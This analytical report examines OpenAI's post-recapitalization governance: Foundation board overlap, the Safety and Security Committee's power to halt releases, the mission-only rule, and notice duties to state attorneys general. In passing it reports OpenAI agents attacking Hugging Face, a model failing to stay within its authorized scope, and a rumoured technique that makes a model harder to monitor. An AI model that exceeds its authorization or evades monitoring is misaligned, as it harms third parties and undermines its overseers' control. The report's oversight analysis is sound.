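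The attorneys general addressed the overlap directly in paragraph 21 of the memorandum, which requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers who know corporate and nonprofit governance must provide the training. It might help a director notice a conflict, but it cannot remove one, and one of the trainers works for the company. By September 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed that the training had taken place, although Not For Private Gain did not expect public confirmation and presumed that OpenAI had complied. The group asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report how directors manage their two roles, including cases where the roles had conflicted.

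### The second nonprofit-only director

The attorneys general also required a small reduction in the overlap between the two boards. By October 28, 2026, the Foundation had to have a director besides Kolter who did not serve on the company's board. Ten months after the recapitalization, it had not named one, and both directors it had added served on both boards.

The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. He also joined the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models, and will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

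His public criticism of the AI industry suggests that he was not chosen to agree with management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI developers in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

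The two states describe the promise differently, and Christiano's appointment seems to fulfill only Delaware's version. The Delaware Department of Justice describes a requirement that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board, and two now do. Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director", where "NFP" means the Foundation, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed. The most natural reading is that one of the seven directors who then sat on both boards should have left the company's. OpenAI seems to have understood it that way in 2025, because it wrote on its website that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

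OpenAI could answer that "current" means a Foundation director at the end of the year. That reading is possible but strained, because it makes the word almost redundant. On the literal reading, the company's board would have lost a member and the number of people with two roles would have fallen by one, but that number rose from seven to nine during the year.

Still, a state would gain little by pressing the point. The paragraph was meant to put a second person on the Foundation's board who owed no duty to stockholders, and the Foundation did that. In November 2025, Not for Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with expertise in the Foundation's oversight work. Christiano fits that description better than most of the directors who could have moved across. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published around the first anniversary of the deal, accepts that the appointment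 met the requirement but calls it the "bare minimum".

### Which directors count as independent

The company's board decides which directors count toward the independent majority that the agreements require. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only one of the nine directors who works for the company, so by the narrowest test eight are independent. But Not For Private Gain rated the commitment "potentially noncompliant" because it considers most of the directors entangled with OpenAI's business. It noted that Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers significant enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

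*OpenAI Report Card* lists further ties, some of which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to the review, Adam D'Angelo, a director, owns a personal stake in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is chief executive of Sierra, which OpenAI counts among its "Frontier Partners". The review calls the pattern self-dealing. The ties alone don't prove this, since a director with an interest in a contract can stay out of the decision on it. Outsiders cannot check whether the directors did so, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

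Under a strict test, if the board decided that these ties made Vélez, Vince, D'Angelo and Taylor not independent, and also excluded Altman, only four of the nine directors would count as independent, one short of a majority. If the board counted any one of those first four as independent, the company would comply. All four sit on the board that decides, and OpenAI has not said publicly what standard the board applies.

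### Dismissing the chief executive

The power to choose directors matters partly because directors can dismiss the chief executive. Before the recapitalization, a simple majority of the Foundation's board could do that, and in November 2023 it did. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the agreement of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a report by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks on the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The analysis came from David Schizer, a Columbia University law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. It is therefore one side's account, although OpenAI could easily have disproved a claim as specific as a two-thirds rule if it were false.

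With eight non-employee directors, two-thirds means six votes, so three directors can keep the chief executive in office. How much harder the rule makes a dismissal depends on the size of the boards. In October 2025 the old rule would have required five of the Foundation's eight directors, or five of the other seven if Altman voted for himself. The new rule required four of six non-employee directors, a slightly smaller proportion. With today's boards, the old rule would take six of the ten Foundation directors other than Altman, and the new rule takes six of eight non-employee directors.

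More importantly, the decision moved from the charity's board to the company's, so Kolter and Christiano, the two charity directors who have no duties to stockholders, cannot vote on it.

The Foundation could get around the threshold through its Class N shares, if its board acts by simple majority and the bylaws contain no further protection for the chief executive. Suppose that four of the company's eight non-employee directors want to dismiss the chief executive and four do not. The motion fails by two votes, but those four, with Kolter and Christiano, make up six of the eleven Foundation directors. They could remove two of the opponents from the company's board, appoint two people who agree with them, and win the next vote by six to two. The group needs the second nonprofit-only director in this situation, because with Kolter alone it would have five votes, too few to remove anyone.

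The Foundation's directors would have to be very determined to remove colleagues in order to dismiss a chief executive whom nearly all the staff backed the last time a board dismissed him. The two-thirds rule therefore gives Altman some protection from a divided company board, but not from a Foundation majority willing to use its full power.

The threshold for dismissing the chief executive is an internal rule that appears in neither the California memorandum nor the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, so the company could raise it further without breaking an express promise to either state. The Foundation could block an increase only if it disproportionately harmed the rights attached to the Class N shares, and nine of the eleven people deciding whether to object would also be company directors.

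## What can the Safety and Security Committee make the company do?

The Foundation can influence the company's decisions indirectly by choosing its directors, and it can intervene directly through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), up to stopping the release of a model. The SSC's authority rests on the written consent of September 2024, the contract between the Foundation and the company, and the mission-only rule in the company's certificate. The consent and the contract are unpublished, so outsiders know only the phrases that the attorneys general repeated in their documents.

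### The written consent

In the consent, signed thirteen months before the recapitalization, the Foundation's directors told the SSC to oversee and review practices at "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates". "The Corporation" is the Foundation, which then ran the business through a subsidiary. The company did not yet exist, so the consent covers it only as an affiliate that the Foundation controls. The Foundation's control is easy to show while it holds the Class N shares. If it gave them up, the company could argue that the consent no longer covered it.

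Under paragraph 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to order safeguards, including a halt to a model's release. This is stronger than the power to oversee and review, which would let the committee object to a safety report but not stop the release. Lesser safeguards could include a filter on dangerous requests, a limit on who may use a model, or more testing before launch. The word "has" implies that the SSC could already order safeguards in October 2025, presumably under the consent. The Foundation's board wrote the consent and can amend it, but must notify Bonta before any material change to the SSC's authority.

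The SSC can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Those thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework grades models by how dangerous their abilities are in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and AI research, and requires stronger safeguards at higher grades. Because the SSC can overrule the framework, OpenAI cannot justify a release to the SSC just by showing that it followed the framework. OpenAI can rewrite the framework, but loosening it would not reduce the SSC's power.

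OpenAI had not added this power to the framework by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. It had last updated the framework in April 2025, before the recapitalization, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year.

### The "effective approval right"

Under the contract, the SSC is supposed to have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. If the SSC has to approve a release, the model stays unreleased until the committee agrees, whereas a power to halt would let the model go out unless the committee objected in time. The difference matters a lot for a committee of part-time directors, who may need weeks to understand a model that the company wants to launch in days.

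The word "effective" makes the promise harder to interpret. It could mean that the right must work in practice, or that the SSC has something that amounts to approval without a formal vote, such as a briefing before each launch and a chance to raise concerns. The right also depends on what OpenAI did before the recapitalization, which Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, partly described in May 2026. He testified that the SSC had asked for more data "prior to final review" and that this had delayed models. If a model waits for the SSC's final review, the committee has a real approval right, at least for the releases it reviews.

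The contract is between the company and the Foundation, so if the company released a model against the SSC's wishes, the Foundation would have to enforce the contract. The Foundation's full board would normally make that decision, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The consent may let the SSC hire lawyers and act on its own, but nobody outside OpenAI and perhaps the two attorneys general's offices can check. Until others can, the Foundation's willingness to sue its own subsidiary is the weakest part of the arrangement.

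### The mission-only rule

Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance its public benefit against the interests of stockholders and others. Under Section 365(b), an informed and disinterested decision about that balance satisfies their duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. An ordinary PBC's directors could therefore release a somewhat risky model because stockholders stood to gain a lot, and a court would rarely interfere.

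In a letter about the May 2025 plan, Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate changed these defaults. The old subsidiary's operating agreement had put the mission first in everything. The attorneys general obtained the change for safety and security only. On those issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and the rule expressly excludes stockholders' financial interests.

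The legal basis is Section 141(a), which puts every Delaware corporation under the direction of its board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the corporation law or the certificate. A certificate can therefore restrict the board or give some of its powers to someone else. A stockholder might still object that Section 365(a) is mandatory, and that a certificate cannot remove the balancing duty for one subject. Both states' documents cite Section 141(a), apparently to answer this objection in advance. It is a good answer, because investors took their stock with the clause already in the certificate, but no court has ruled on the question for this company.

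The rule also covers the "actions and decisions" of the SSC's members. It is odd for one corporation's certificate to mention another's committee, but the purpose is fairly clear. If the SSC asks for a halt, the company's directors cannot cite the expense of the delay as a reason to refuse.

If a two-month delay would cost the company $1 billion in sales, an ordinary PBC director could weigh that loss against the danger of releasing the model now. A director of OpenAI's PBC must ignore it as a loss to stockholders, but could still count it as a loss to the mission, because OpenAI argues that a laboratory short of capital falls behind. Directors can therefore usually justify the same decision on mission grounds.

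A reported feature of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, shows how hard it would be to enforce the line between stockholders' interests and humanity's. The Information reported that OpenAI used a technique that makes the model smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor, though Not For Private Gain cites this as a rumor. If the report is right, the directors should have ignored the savings to stockholders, but they could have said that a smarter model serves humanity better.

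Anyone trying to enforce the rule would therefore need to know the directors' reasons at the time. Not for Private Gain hoped in 2025 that the attorneys general would require the SSC to record in writing, when it makes a decision, that it had considered only the mission, but the memorandum does not require such records. Paragraph 8 also states only that the certificate contains the rule. Not for Private Gain rated this commitment "potentially noncompliant" in 2026 because of that year's safety incidents. On a literal reading, however, OpenAI has kept the commitment, because the rule is in the certificate. A director who ignored the rule would be breaching the certificate rather than paragraph 8.

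### What the chair may see and attend

Kolter's observer rights cover meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus any other material they receive about AI and AGI safety and security. His access includes the committee that sets executives' pay, so he could find out whether the company rewards its managers for launching models quickly.

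These rights depend on what reaches the board. Paragraph 10 does not entitle Kolter to attend managers' meetings, inspect test results that no director has asked for, or question engineers. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, so he would not have learned of the attack in that time even from complete board papers. He could ask for more under the Support and Services Agreement, or the SSC could demand information before approving a release, as he testified it had done.

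The memorandum gives observation rights only to the chair. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is a second observer, which goes beyond what California required. A third member of the SSC would have to come from the nine directors who serve on both boards.

### How far "safety and security" reaches

The public texts describe the SSC's remit and the mission-only rule in slightly different words, and much depends on the differences.

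| Source of authority | Words that set its reach |
|---|---|
| Written consent | Safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment" |
| Approval contract | Company actions "relating to safety and security as described above" |
| Power to order safeguards | Steps "up to and including" a halt to a model's release |
| Mission-only rule | "Safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" |

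**Training runs.** The word "development" naturally includes training a model, and the contract's "as described above" refers back to the consent, so the SSC's approval right should include training. The company's best counterargument rests on the phrase "up to and including", which usually marks the top of a range. If halting a release is the strongest measure the SSC can require, stopping a training run may be beyond its power, since that can waste a lot of expensive computing. The Foundation could reply that the phrase describes what the SSC can do about a release and does not limit its approval right. The Foundation has the stronger argument, but the contract may settle the question either way.

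OpenAI's engineers and automated agents use models long before customers do. "Release" does not describe this internal use well, but "deployment" may, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models deployed internally. OpenAI also says on its website that the SSC governs the safety practices of "all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group".

The SSC matters more here because other rules are weaker. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and a European code. OpenAI faces state penalties if it breaks that framework, but the framework applies largely to models deployed externally, according to Not For Private Gain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. In his complaint against the Foundation and the company, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be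 dangerous "without proper oversight". It is not publicly known whether the company thought such tests needed the SSC's approval.

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the contract. Supplying a model to the military is a form of deployment, so the safeguards on that model seem to be within the SSC's remit. The decision to accept the Pentagon as a customer is harder to fit into "processes and practices". The mission-only rule might apply more broadly, because its wording is not limited to models. Under that rule, the company's directors had to leave the contract's revenue out of their decision if they regarded military use as a safety issue, but could count it if they regarded the deal as an ordinary sale.

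**Lobbying.** Lobbying is neither model development nor deployment, so the SSC almost certainly has no approval right over it. Whether the mission-only rule covers lobbying is less clear. Suppose the company lobbied against a bill that required safety tests on new models. The bill would concern safety, and stockholders would bear the cost of the tests, so a strict reader could say that the directors must ignore that cost. But the rule does not mention lobbying, and courts are unlikely to stretch a limit on directors' discretion that far. The Delaware Department of Justice summarized the rule as applying to issues related to the enterprise "and its technology", which also suggests that the rule was aimed mainly at the models.

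In all four cases someone has to decide whether an issue counts as safety and security, and none of the public texts assigns that decision to anyone. In practice the company's managers probably decide first, since they choose what to bring to the SSC, and an issue they classify as commercial may never reach it. The contract could solve this by defining the phrase or by letting the SSC rule on its own remit. The Foundation promised to send the contract to Bonta's office, so the state should know whether it does either, but the public cannot know.

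### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charity. A jury found for OpenAI in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the SSC's requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed a model on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

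Kolter's sworn testimony about two formal delays answers one criticism made when the recapitalization closed. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was illusory because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI on most other points, rated the commitment on halting releases "compliant" because of that testimony.

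Still, the passages the group quotes do not identify the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the risks that worried the SSC. Kolter also described requests rather than orders. The lack of pushback could mean the company respects the SSC, or that the SSC has asked only for things the company was willing to do. The attorneys general wanted the SSC to be able to stop a release that the company badly wanted to make, and the public record contains no example of it doing so.

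Staffing is a bigger doubt, because the SSC's members are part-time directors who must judge the work of a company with thousands of employees. In 2025 Not for Private Gain called for full-time staff and consulting experts, so that the SSC would be "more than a rubber stamp". The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization, and Kolter confirmed at the trial that it had only recently begun hiring. The hires it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. In September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive, and there was no public sign of anyone working for the SSC.

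The SSC might borrow company employees under the Support and Services Agreement. They would know the models well, but they would be reviewing their colleagues' work and would return to the company afterward. Christiano wrote on joining that he hoped to provide the SSC with expertise and assistance. His appointment helps with expertise, but he is one more part-time director and cannot replace a staff.

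Without its own staff, the SSC depends on the company's safety teams for most of what it knows. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, the month before. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. If the newspaper was right, the SSC lost an important source of information and had no known staff to do the assessments itself.

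Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified at the trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain considers this a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of what they promised the attorneys general.

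That criticism is partly unfair. The question was about research, the Foundation does not do safety research, and the people who make models safe day to day work for the company. But Taylor left out safety oversight, the function the states worked hardest to keep in the charity. The Delaware Department of Justice called the SSC "a critical decision maker" on safety and security for the whole enterprise, and a grantmaking organization does not need a committee that can halt a release. Taylor also testified that the nonprofit and the company have the same mission, California Insider reported. They do on paper, which may explain why he saw no gap, but outside safety and security the two boards have different duties to that mission.

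### Astra and its successor

The SSC's power should have mattered most in August and September 2026. OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might have reached the "critical" level in cyberattack, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. On August 18, it said it had paused many Astra training and testing jobs until they met stricter security rules. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, confirmed the critical level on September 1 and began releasing Astra on September 3, as AFP reported.

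The framework offered little guidance for these decisions. OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that grade, but had not done so when it graded Astra critical. Not For Private Gain described the measures OpenAI then took, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, as improvised. With no threshold to apply, someone had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and the SSC exists to make or review such decisions.

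No public evidence shows whether the SSC decided anything about Astra. OpenAI's August announcement said "we" when describing the decision to require stricter security, which could mean the managers, the SSC or both. The two formal delays Kolter testified about in May were too early to be part of these events. OpenAI said in July that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in August it cited that attack as one reason for the new safeguards. The SSC may therefore have influenced the pause through the investigation, but this is an inference.

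Even less is known about the SSC's role in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release after it failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on September 28. The SSC may have ordered the halt, approved a decision managers had already made, or learned of it afterward. Earlier that month, Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC had required safeguards or delayed or halted a model.

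## Which later changes need the nonprofit's approval or notice to the states?

The Foundation's power over the company's directors and the SSC's power over releases both rest on documents that can be amended. Under the agreements with the two states, the company needs the Foundation's written approval for some changes. For some, the Foundation must notify the attorneys general in advance, which gives the states time to react but no power to block the change. Some changes require both approval and notice, and some important ones require neither.

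### Six changes the Foundation can block

Under paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. amend any provision of Article III of its certificate, which states its mission;
3. agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets;
4. issue more Class N shares;
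5. create or issue stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B stock;
6. change its certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares.

A Deemed Liquidation Event is a deal, usually a merger or a sale of the company, that entitles investors to payment as if the company had shut down and divided its assets.

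According to Not for Private Gain, Article IV of the certificate contains the same approval rights. If the company went ahead without approval, it would therefore violate its certificate, and the Foundation would breach its agreement with California.

Not for Private Gain described these rights in 2025 as "robust". They are robust against investors, because the Foundation could refuse a new mission even if every other stockholder wanted one. They offer much less protection against the directors, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. When that board proposes a change, mostly the same people decide whether to approve it. Notice to the states matters because it involves officials who sit on neither board.

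### Four changes that require notice

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the California attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission as the certificate states it;
- an amendment to the certificate that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its other Class N rights;
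- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Delaware's paragraph 17 covers all of these except the headquarters, according to Not For Private Gain. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its right only as "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", but the critics' 2025 analysis, which cites the Delaware statement, gives a notice period of 21 days for Delaware too.

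A merger that handed the company to a new owner would need both approval and notice, while a change to the Governance Guidelines would need only approval. If the company sold ChatGPT to a rival but kept its research laboratories, the Foundation would have to approve the sale of such a large asset. But the Foundation would still control the rest of the company, so the sale would probably not count as a change of control and the states would have no right to 21 days' notice.

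Bylaw changes also require no notice to the states, because the notice clause covers only amendments to the certificate. For example, a new bylaw might make directors wait six months after their appointment before taking their seats. The Foundation could block this bylaw because it would weaken the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but if the Foundation agreed to the change, it would not have to tell either state.

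The headquarters clause requires the Foundation to give notice before consenting to a move, but moving the company's headquarters is not among the six actions that need the Foundation's approval. The company's managers could argue that they never needed its consent, so no notice was due. California would answer that the clause would then have almost no effect on the company's headquarters, and that paragraph 1 contains a separate promise to keep them in the state.

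The company needs the Foundation's approval before it signs a binding merger agreement, and the Foundation must notify the attorneys general before it approves. The attorneys general should therefore learn of a merger at least three weeks before the company is bound to it. The public may not learn of it then, since the memorandum does not require anyone to publish a notice. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no event that had triggered the requirement and no amendment to the certificate since the recapitalization.

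### What a state could do in 21 days

Paragraph 20 sets out when the 21 days begin. A notice counts as filed when it reaches the attorney general's office during business hours. If it arrives after 5 p.m., on a weekend or on a holiday, it counts from the next business day. The notice must contain all the facts the attorney general needs to evaluate the change, and a notice without them is "incomplete and not deemed filed". He can also ask for more information, which the Foundation must supply promptly.

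The attorney general may hire outside experts to review the transaction. The Foundation must pay their reasonable costs and the office's own direct costs, including administrative ones, and the memorandum sets no fixed limit on the total. The clause does not require the company to pay anything, even if it wanted the transaction.

The table follows a hypothetical notice of a merger that would put the company under another technology firm's control. The notice arrives on a Friday evening.

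| Time | What the state could do |
|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Nothing yet; the notice arrives too late to count that day |
| Monday, day 0 | The 21 days begin if the notice is complete; staff look for missing facts |
| Days 1–2 | Request the draft merger agreement, board papers and valuation; compare notes with Delaware |
| Days 3–4 | Hire financial and legal experts |
| Days 7–11 | Experts study the terms while staff question the Foundation's directors |
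| Days 14–15 | The attorney general decides whether to accept the merger, ask for changes or prepare to sue |
| Days 16–18 | Lawyers negotiate with the Foundation and draft a request for an emergency court order |
| Monday, day 21 | The Foundation may give its consent |

In this example the state has fifteen working days, or fewer if there is a holiday, which is very little time to review a company of this size. Jennings took more than a year to review the recapitalization. California acted quickly at the end of its review. OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, 2025, and Bonta's office signed the memorandum on October 27, seventeen days after the first notice. But his staff had already been studying OpenAI for a long time, and they would not have that head start with a surprise merger.

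Preparing a lawsuit can also take longer than the notice period. Bonta discussed his office's investigation of OpenAI at a conference in September 2026 and sued in November, at least a month later, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The comparison is rough, because that complaint concerned dozens of incidents and a request to pause a merger could be narrower, but it suggests that the office would have to begin drafting before its experts had finished.

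The rule on incomplete notices is probably the state's best tool. If the Foundation left out the price or the buyer's plans for the SSC, Bonta could reply that the 21 days had not begun. But a request for further information does not by itself pause the 21 days, and the memorandum does not specify who decides whether a notice was complete. If the Foundation thought its notice was complete, it could consent on day 21 by its own count, and the state would have to dispute that in court.

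The state has no veto, even when it receives proper notice. Paragraph 20 mentions the attorney general's costs in "making the determination", which suggests that he would rule on the change, but no paragraph gives him that power. If Bonta objected on day 20, the Foundation could still consent the next day unless a judge stopped it. Notice is useful because he could go to court before the merger closed, when a judge could still prevent it without having to separate two companies.

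### Hypothetical changes

Each of the following changes would weaken or alter the arrangement that the attorneys general accepted. The Foundation itself would make several of them, so those involve no separate approval.

| Change | Does the company need the Foundation's approval? | Must the states have notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Company rewrites its mission | Yes | Yes, 21 days |
| Company deletes only the mission-only rule | Yes | Unclear; probably not 21 days |
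| Foundation gives up its Class N shares | Foundation's own decision | Unclear; probably 21 days |
| Foundation narrows the SSC's authority | Foundation's own decision | Yes in California, with no set period |
| Foundation amends its own mission | Foundation's own decision | No, unless the company's mission changes too |
| Company sells new stock with no vote on directors | No | No |
| Foundation gives away some of its ordinary stock | Foundation's own decision | No |

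Not For Private Gain notes that the company sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, rather than ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. The company can use that version in a job advertisement without approval or notice. To put it into Article III, however, the company would need the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would have to give both states 21 days' notice before agreeing.

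**Deleting the mission-only rule.** Suppose the company kept its mission and deleted only the rule that directors must ignore stockholders' interests on safety and security. Not for Private Gain cites the second paragraph of Article III for that rule, so the Foundation would have to approve the deletion. On a literal reading, the 21-day requirement would not apply, because the mission would be unchanged and the rule is a duty of the company's directors rather than a right attached to the Class N shares.

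California could reply that the rule determines how far the mission prevails, so deleting it changes the mission in substance. It could also reply that the rule covers decisions by the SSC's members, so deleting it would materially change the SSC's authority, which requires advance notice under paragraph 11. Both replies are arguable, but the second is weak because the SSC could still halt a release without the rule. The state's best argument is that the certificate would no longer contain a clause that paragraph 8 says it contains. That would let the state claim a breach, though perhaps only after the deletion. The rule was the main safety concession of 2025, and the parties could have closed this gap by adding it to the notice list.

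Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. If it acts by simple majority, six of its eleven directors could approve giving them up.

If the Foundation surrendered the shares, it would lose its approval rights, and the company could then propose a new mission without asking it. The notice requirement would also lose most of its force, because notice is due only before the Foundation consents to something, and the company would no longer need its consent. The promises that the company will have the same mission as the Foundation and that the company's certificate contains the mission-only rule do not depend on the shares. California could still accuse the Foundation of breaking them, but the Foundation could no longer make the company comply.

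Whether the surrender itself requires notice depends on the phrase "change of control", which the memorandum does not define. The Foundation could argue that the phrase refers to a buyer taking over, and that giving up its own shares would be its own decision, not consent to someone else's. California could answer that the Foundation controls the company through these shares and would be handing that control to others. California has the better argument, because the board can be free to make a decision and still have to give three weeks' notice of it, and the parties are unlikely to have wanted notice of an office move but not of this. Delaware's department describes its right broadly enough to cover a surrender, although the exact words of paragraph 17 may be narrower.

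**Narrowing the SSC's authority.** The Foundation's board could amend the written consent that gives the SSC its powers, or agree with the company to amend their contract. The memorandum requires "advance notice" of any material change to the SSC's authority but doesn't specify how many days. The rules on complete notices and paid experts apply only to the 21-day list. If the board told Bonta's office on Monday that it would remove internal testing from the SSC's remit on Tuesday, it could claim to have complied. A court would probably require a reasonable period, since notice is of little use without time to respond, but the state would have to win that argument after the change took effect.

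The board could weaken the SSC without changing its formal powers, and so without owing notice, for example by replacing its most skeptical member or refusing to pay for technical staff. The published accounts of Delaware's statement do not mention a separate notice requirement for the SSC.

**Changing the Foundation's own mission.** The approval list and the notice list cover only the company's mission, so the Foundation could amend its own purpose without triggering either, subject to the limits of charity law. Such a change is plausible, since OpenAI had already rewritten its 2015 purpose by 2020, and Not For Private Gain cites a February 2026 Fortune article that counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement in nine years.

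Paragraph 3 is an indirect safeguard because it says that the company's mission will be identical to the Foundation's. If the Foundation changed its mission, the company would have to amend Article III to match, and the Foundation would then owe the states 21 days' notice. By that point, the Foundation would already have changed the mission that its directors have a duty to serve.

**Diluting the Foundation's stake.** The company can sell stock to investors without asking the Foundation, as long as the stock carries no vote on the election of directors. This has probably happened already. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of it came from new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

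The Foundation's stake could fall further. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, a guide for investors, cites a projection that OpenAI will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. It also reports talks on a private funding round that would value the company above $1.2 trillion. If the March money covers part of the gap and OpenAI raises the other $158 billion by selling new stock at a valuation of $1.2 trillion before the sale, the Foundation's stake would fall to about 19.7%. The Foundation would keep its Class N rights but have a smaller share of any profits and fewer votes against the removal of a director.

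The Foundation could also reduce its stake directly. In July 2026, Forbes reported that OpenAI had suggested AI companies give the federal government 5% of their stock. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether its 5% would be new stock, which would dilute all shareholders, or existing shares, which could include the Foundation's. If all of it came from the Foundation, the Foundation would lose stock worth about $43 billion at the March valuation, and its stake would fall to about 17%. The notice list does not cover such a gift, because the Foundation's ordinary stock is separate from its Class N shares. Its directors would have to justify the gift under charity law, and Bonta could ask about it at his regular meetings with them.

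### The planned public offering

An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of stock to the public, would raise several of these questions at once. According to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner 2026), OpenAI confidentially filed a draft S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, and disclosed the filing on June 8, 2026, without setting a date for the offering. An S-1 describes a company's business, finances and stock to prospective investors. Filing confidentially lets the SEC comment on a draft before the public can read it.

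The offering has since slipped. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, CNBC reported. The Financial Times later reported that Altman thought an IPO unlikely before 2027, according to SmartAsset. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav that cites Reuters. OpenAI has not published its S-1, so the terms for what would happen to the Class N shares are not public.

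Selling ordinary stock to the public would not by itself require the Foundation's approval if the new shares had no vote on directors. It would not normally be a change of control either, because the Foundation would still choose the board, so the states might have no right to 21 days' notice. They would still hear of the offering through the press and their regular meetings with OpenAI.

Preparations for an IPO are more likely to involve the Foundation. Companies usually rewrite their certificate and bylaws before an IPO, partly to convert early investors' preferred stock into common stock. The Foundation would have to approve any change to the mission article and any other amendment that disproportionately harmed its Class N rights. It would also have to approve new Governance Guidelines, which a listed company would probably need. Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to publish any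 approvals it gives for the offering, but the agreements do not require that.

Investors in a public offering may ask for some say in choosing directors. If the company gave public stockholders that right by amending the certificate, the Foundation would have to approve the amendment and give 21 days' notice, since it would lose its sole power to appoint the board. If the Foundation instead surrendered its Class N shares on the day of the offering, investors could gain at least as much power, but whether the Foundation had to give notice would depend on the disputed meaning of "change of control". A state that wanted to protect the arrangement should settle that question with the Foundation before the offering.

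American stock exchanges accept companies in which one holder elects the board, so a listing would not force the Foundation to give up the shares that let it do so. But if investors were willing to pay more for stock with votes, the Foundation's directors could be tempted to give those shares up, because a higher price would raise the value of the Foundation's own holding.

The public cannot tell whether the SSC's contract would end at an IPO, as private companies' agreements with investors often do. The memorandum bars termination of the Support and Services Agreement without the Foundation's consent, but it has no such provision for the SSC's contract. The promise that the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt releases should survive an IPO, and ending the contract would require advance notice to California. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its annual report that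 both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will continue.

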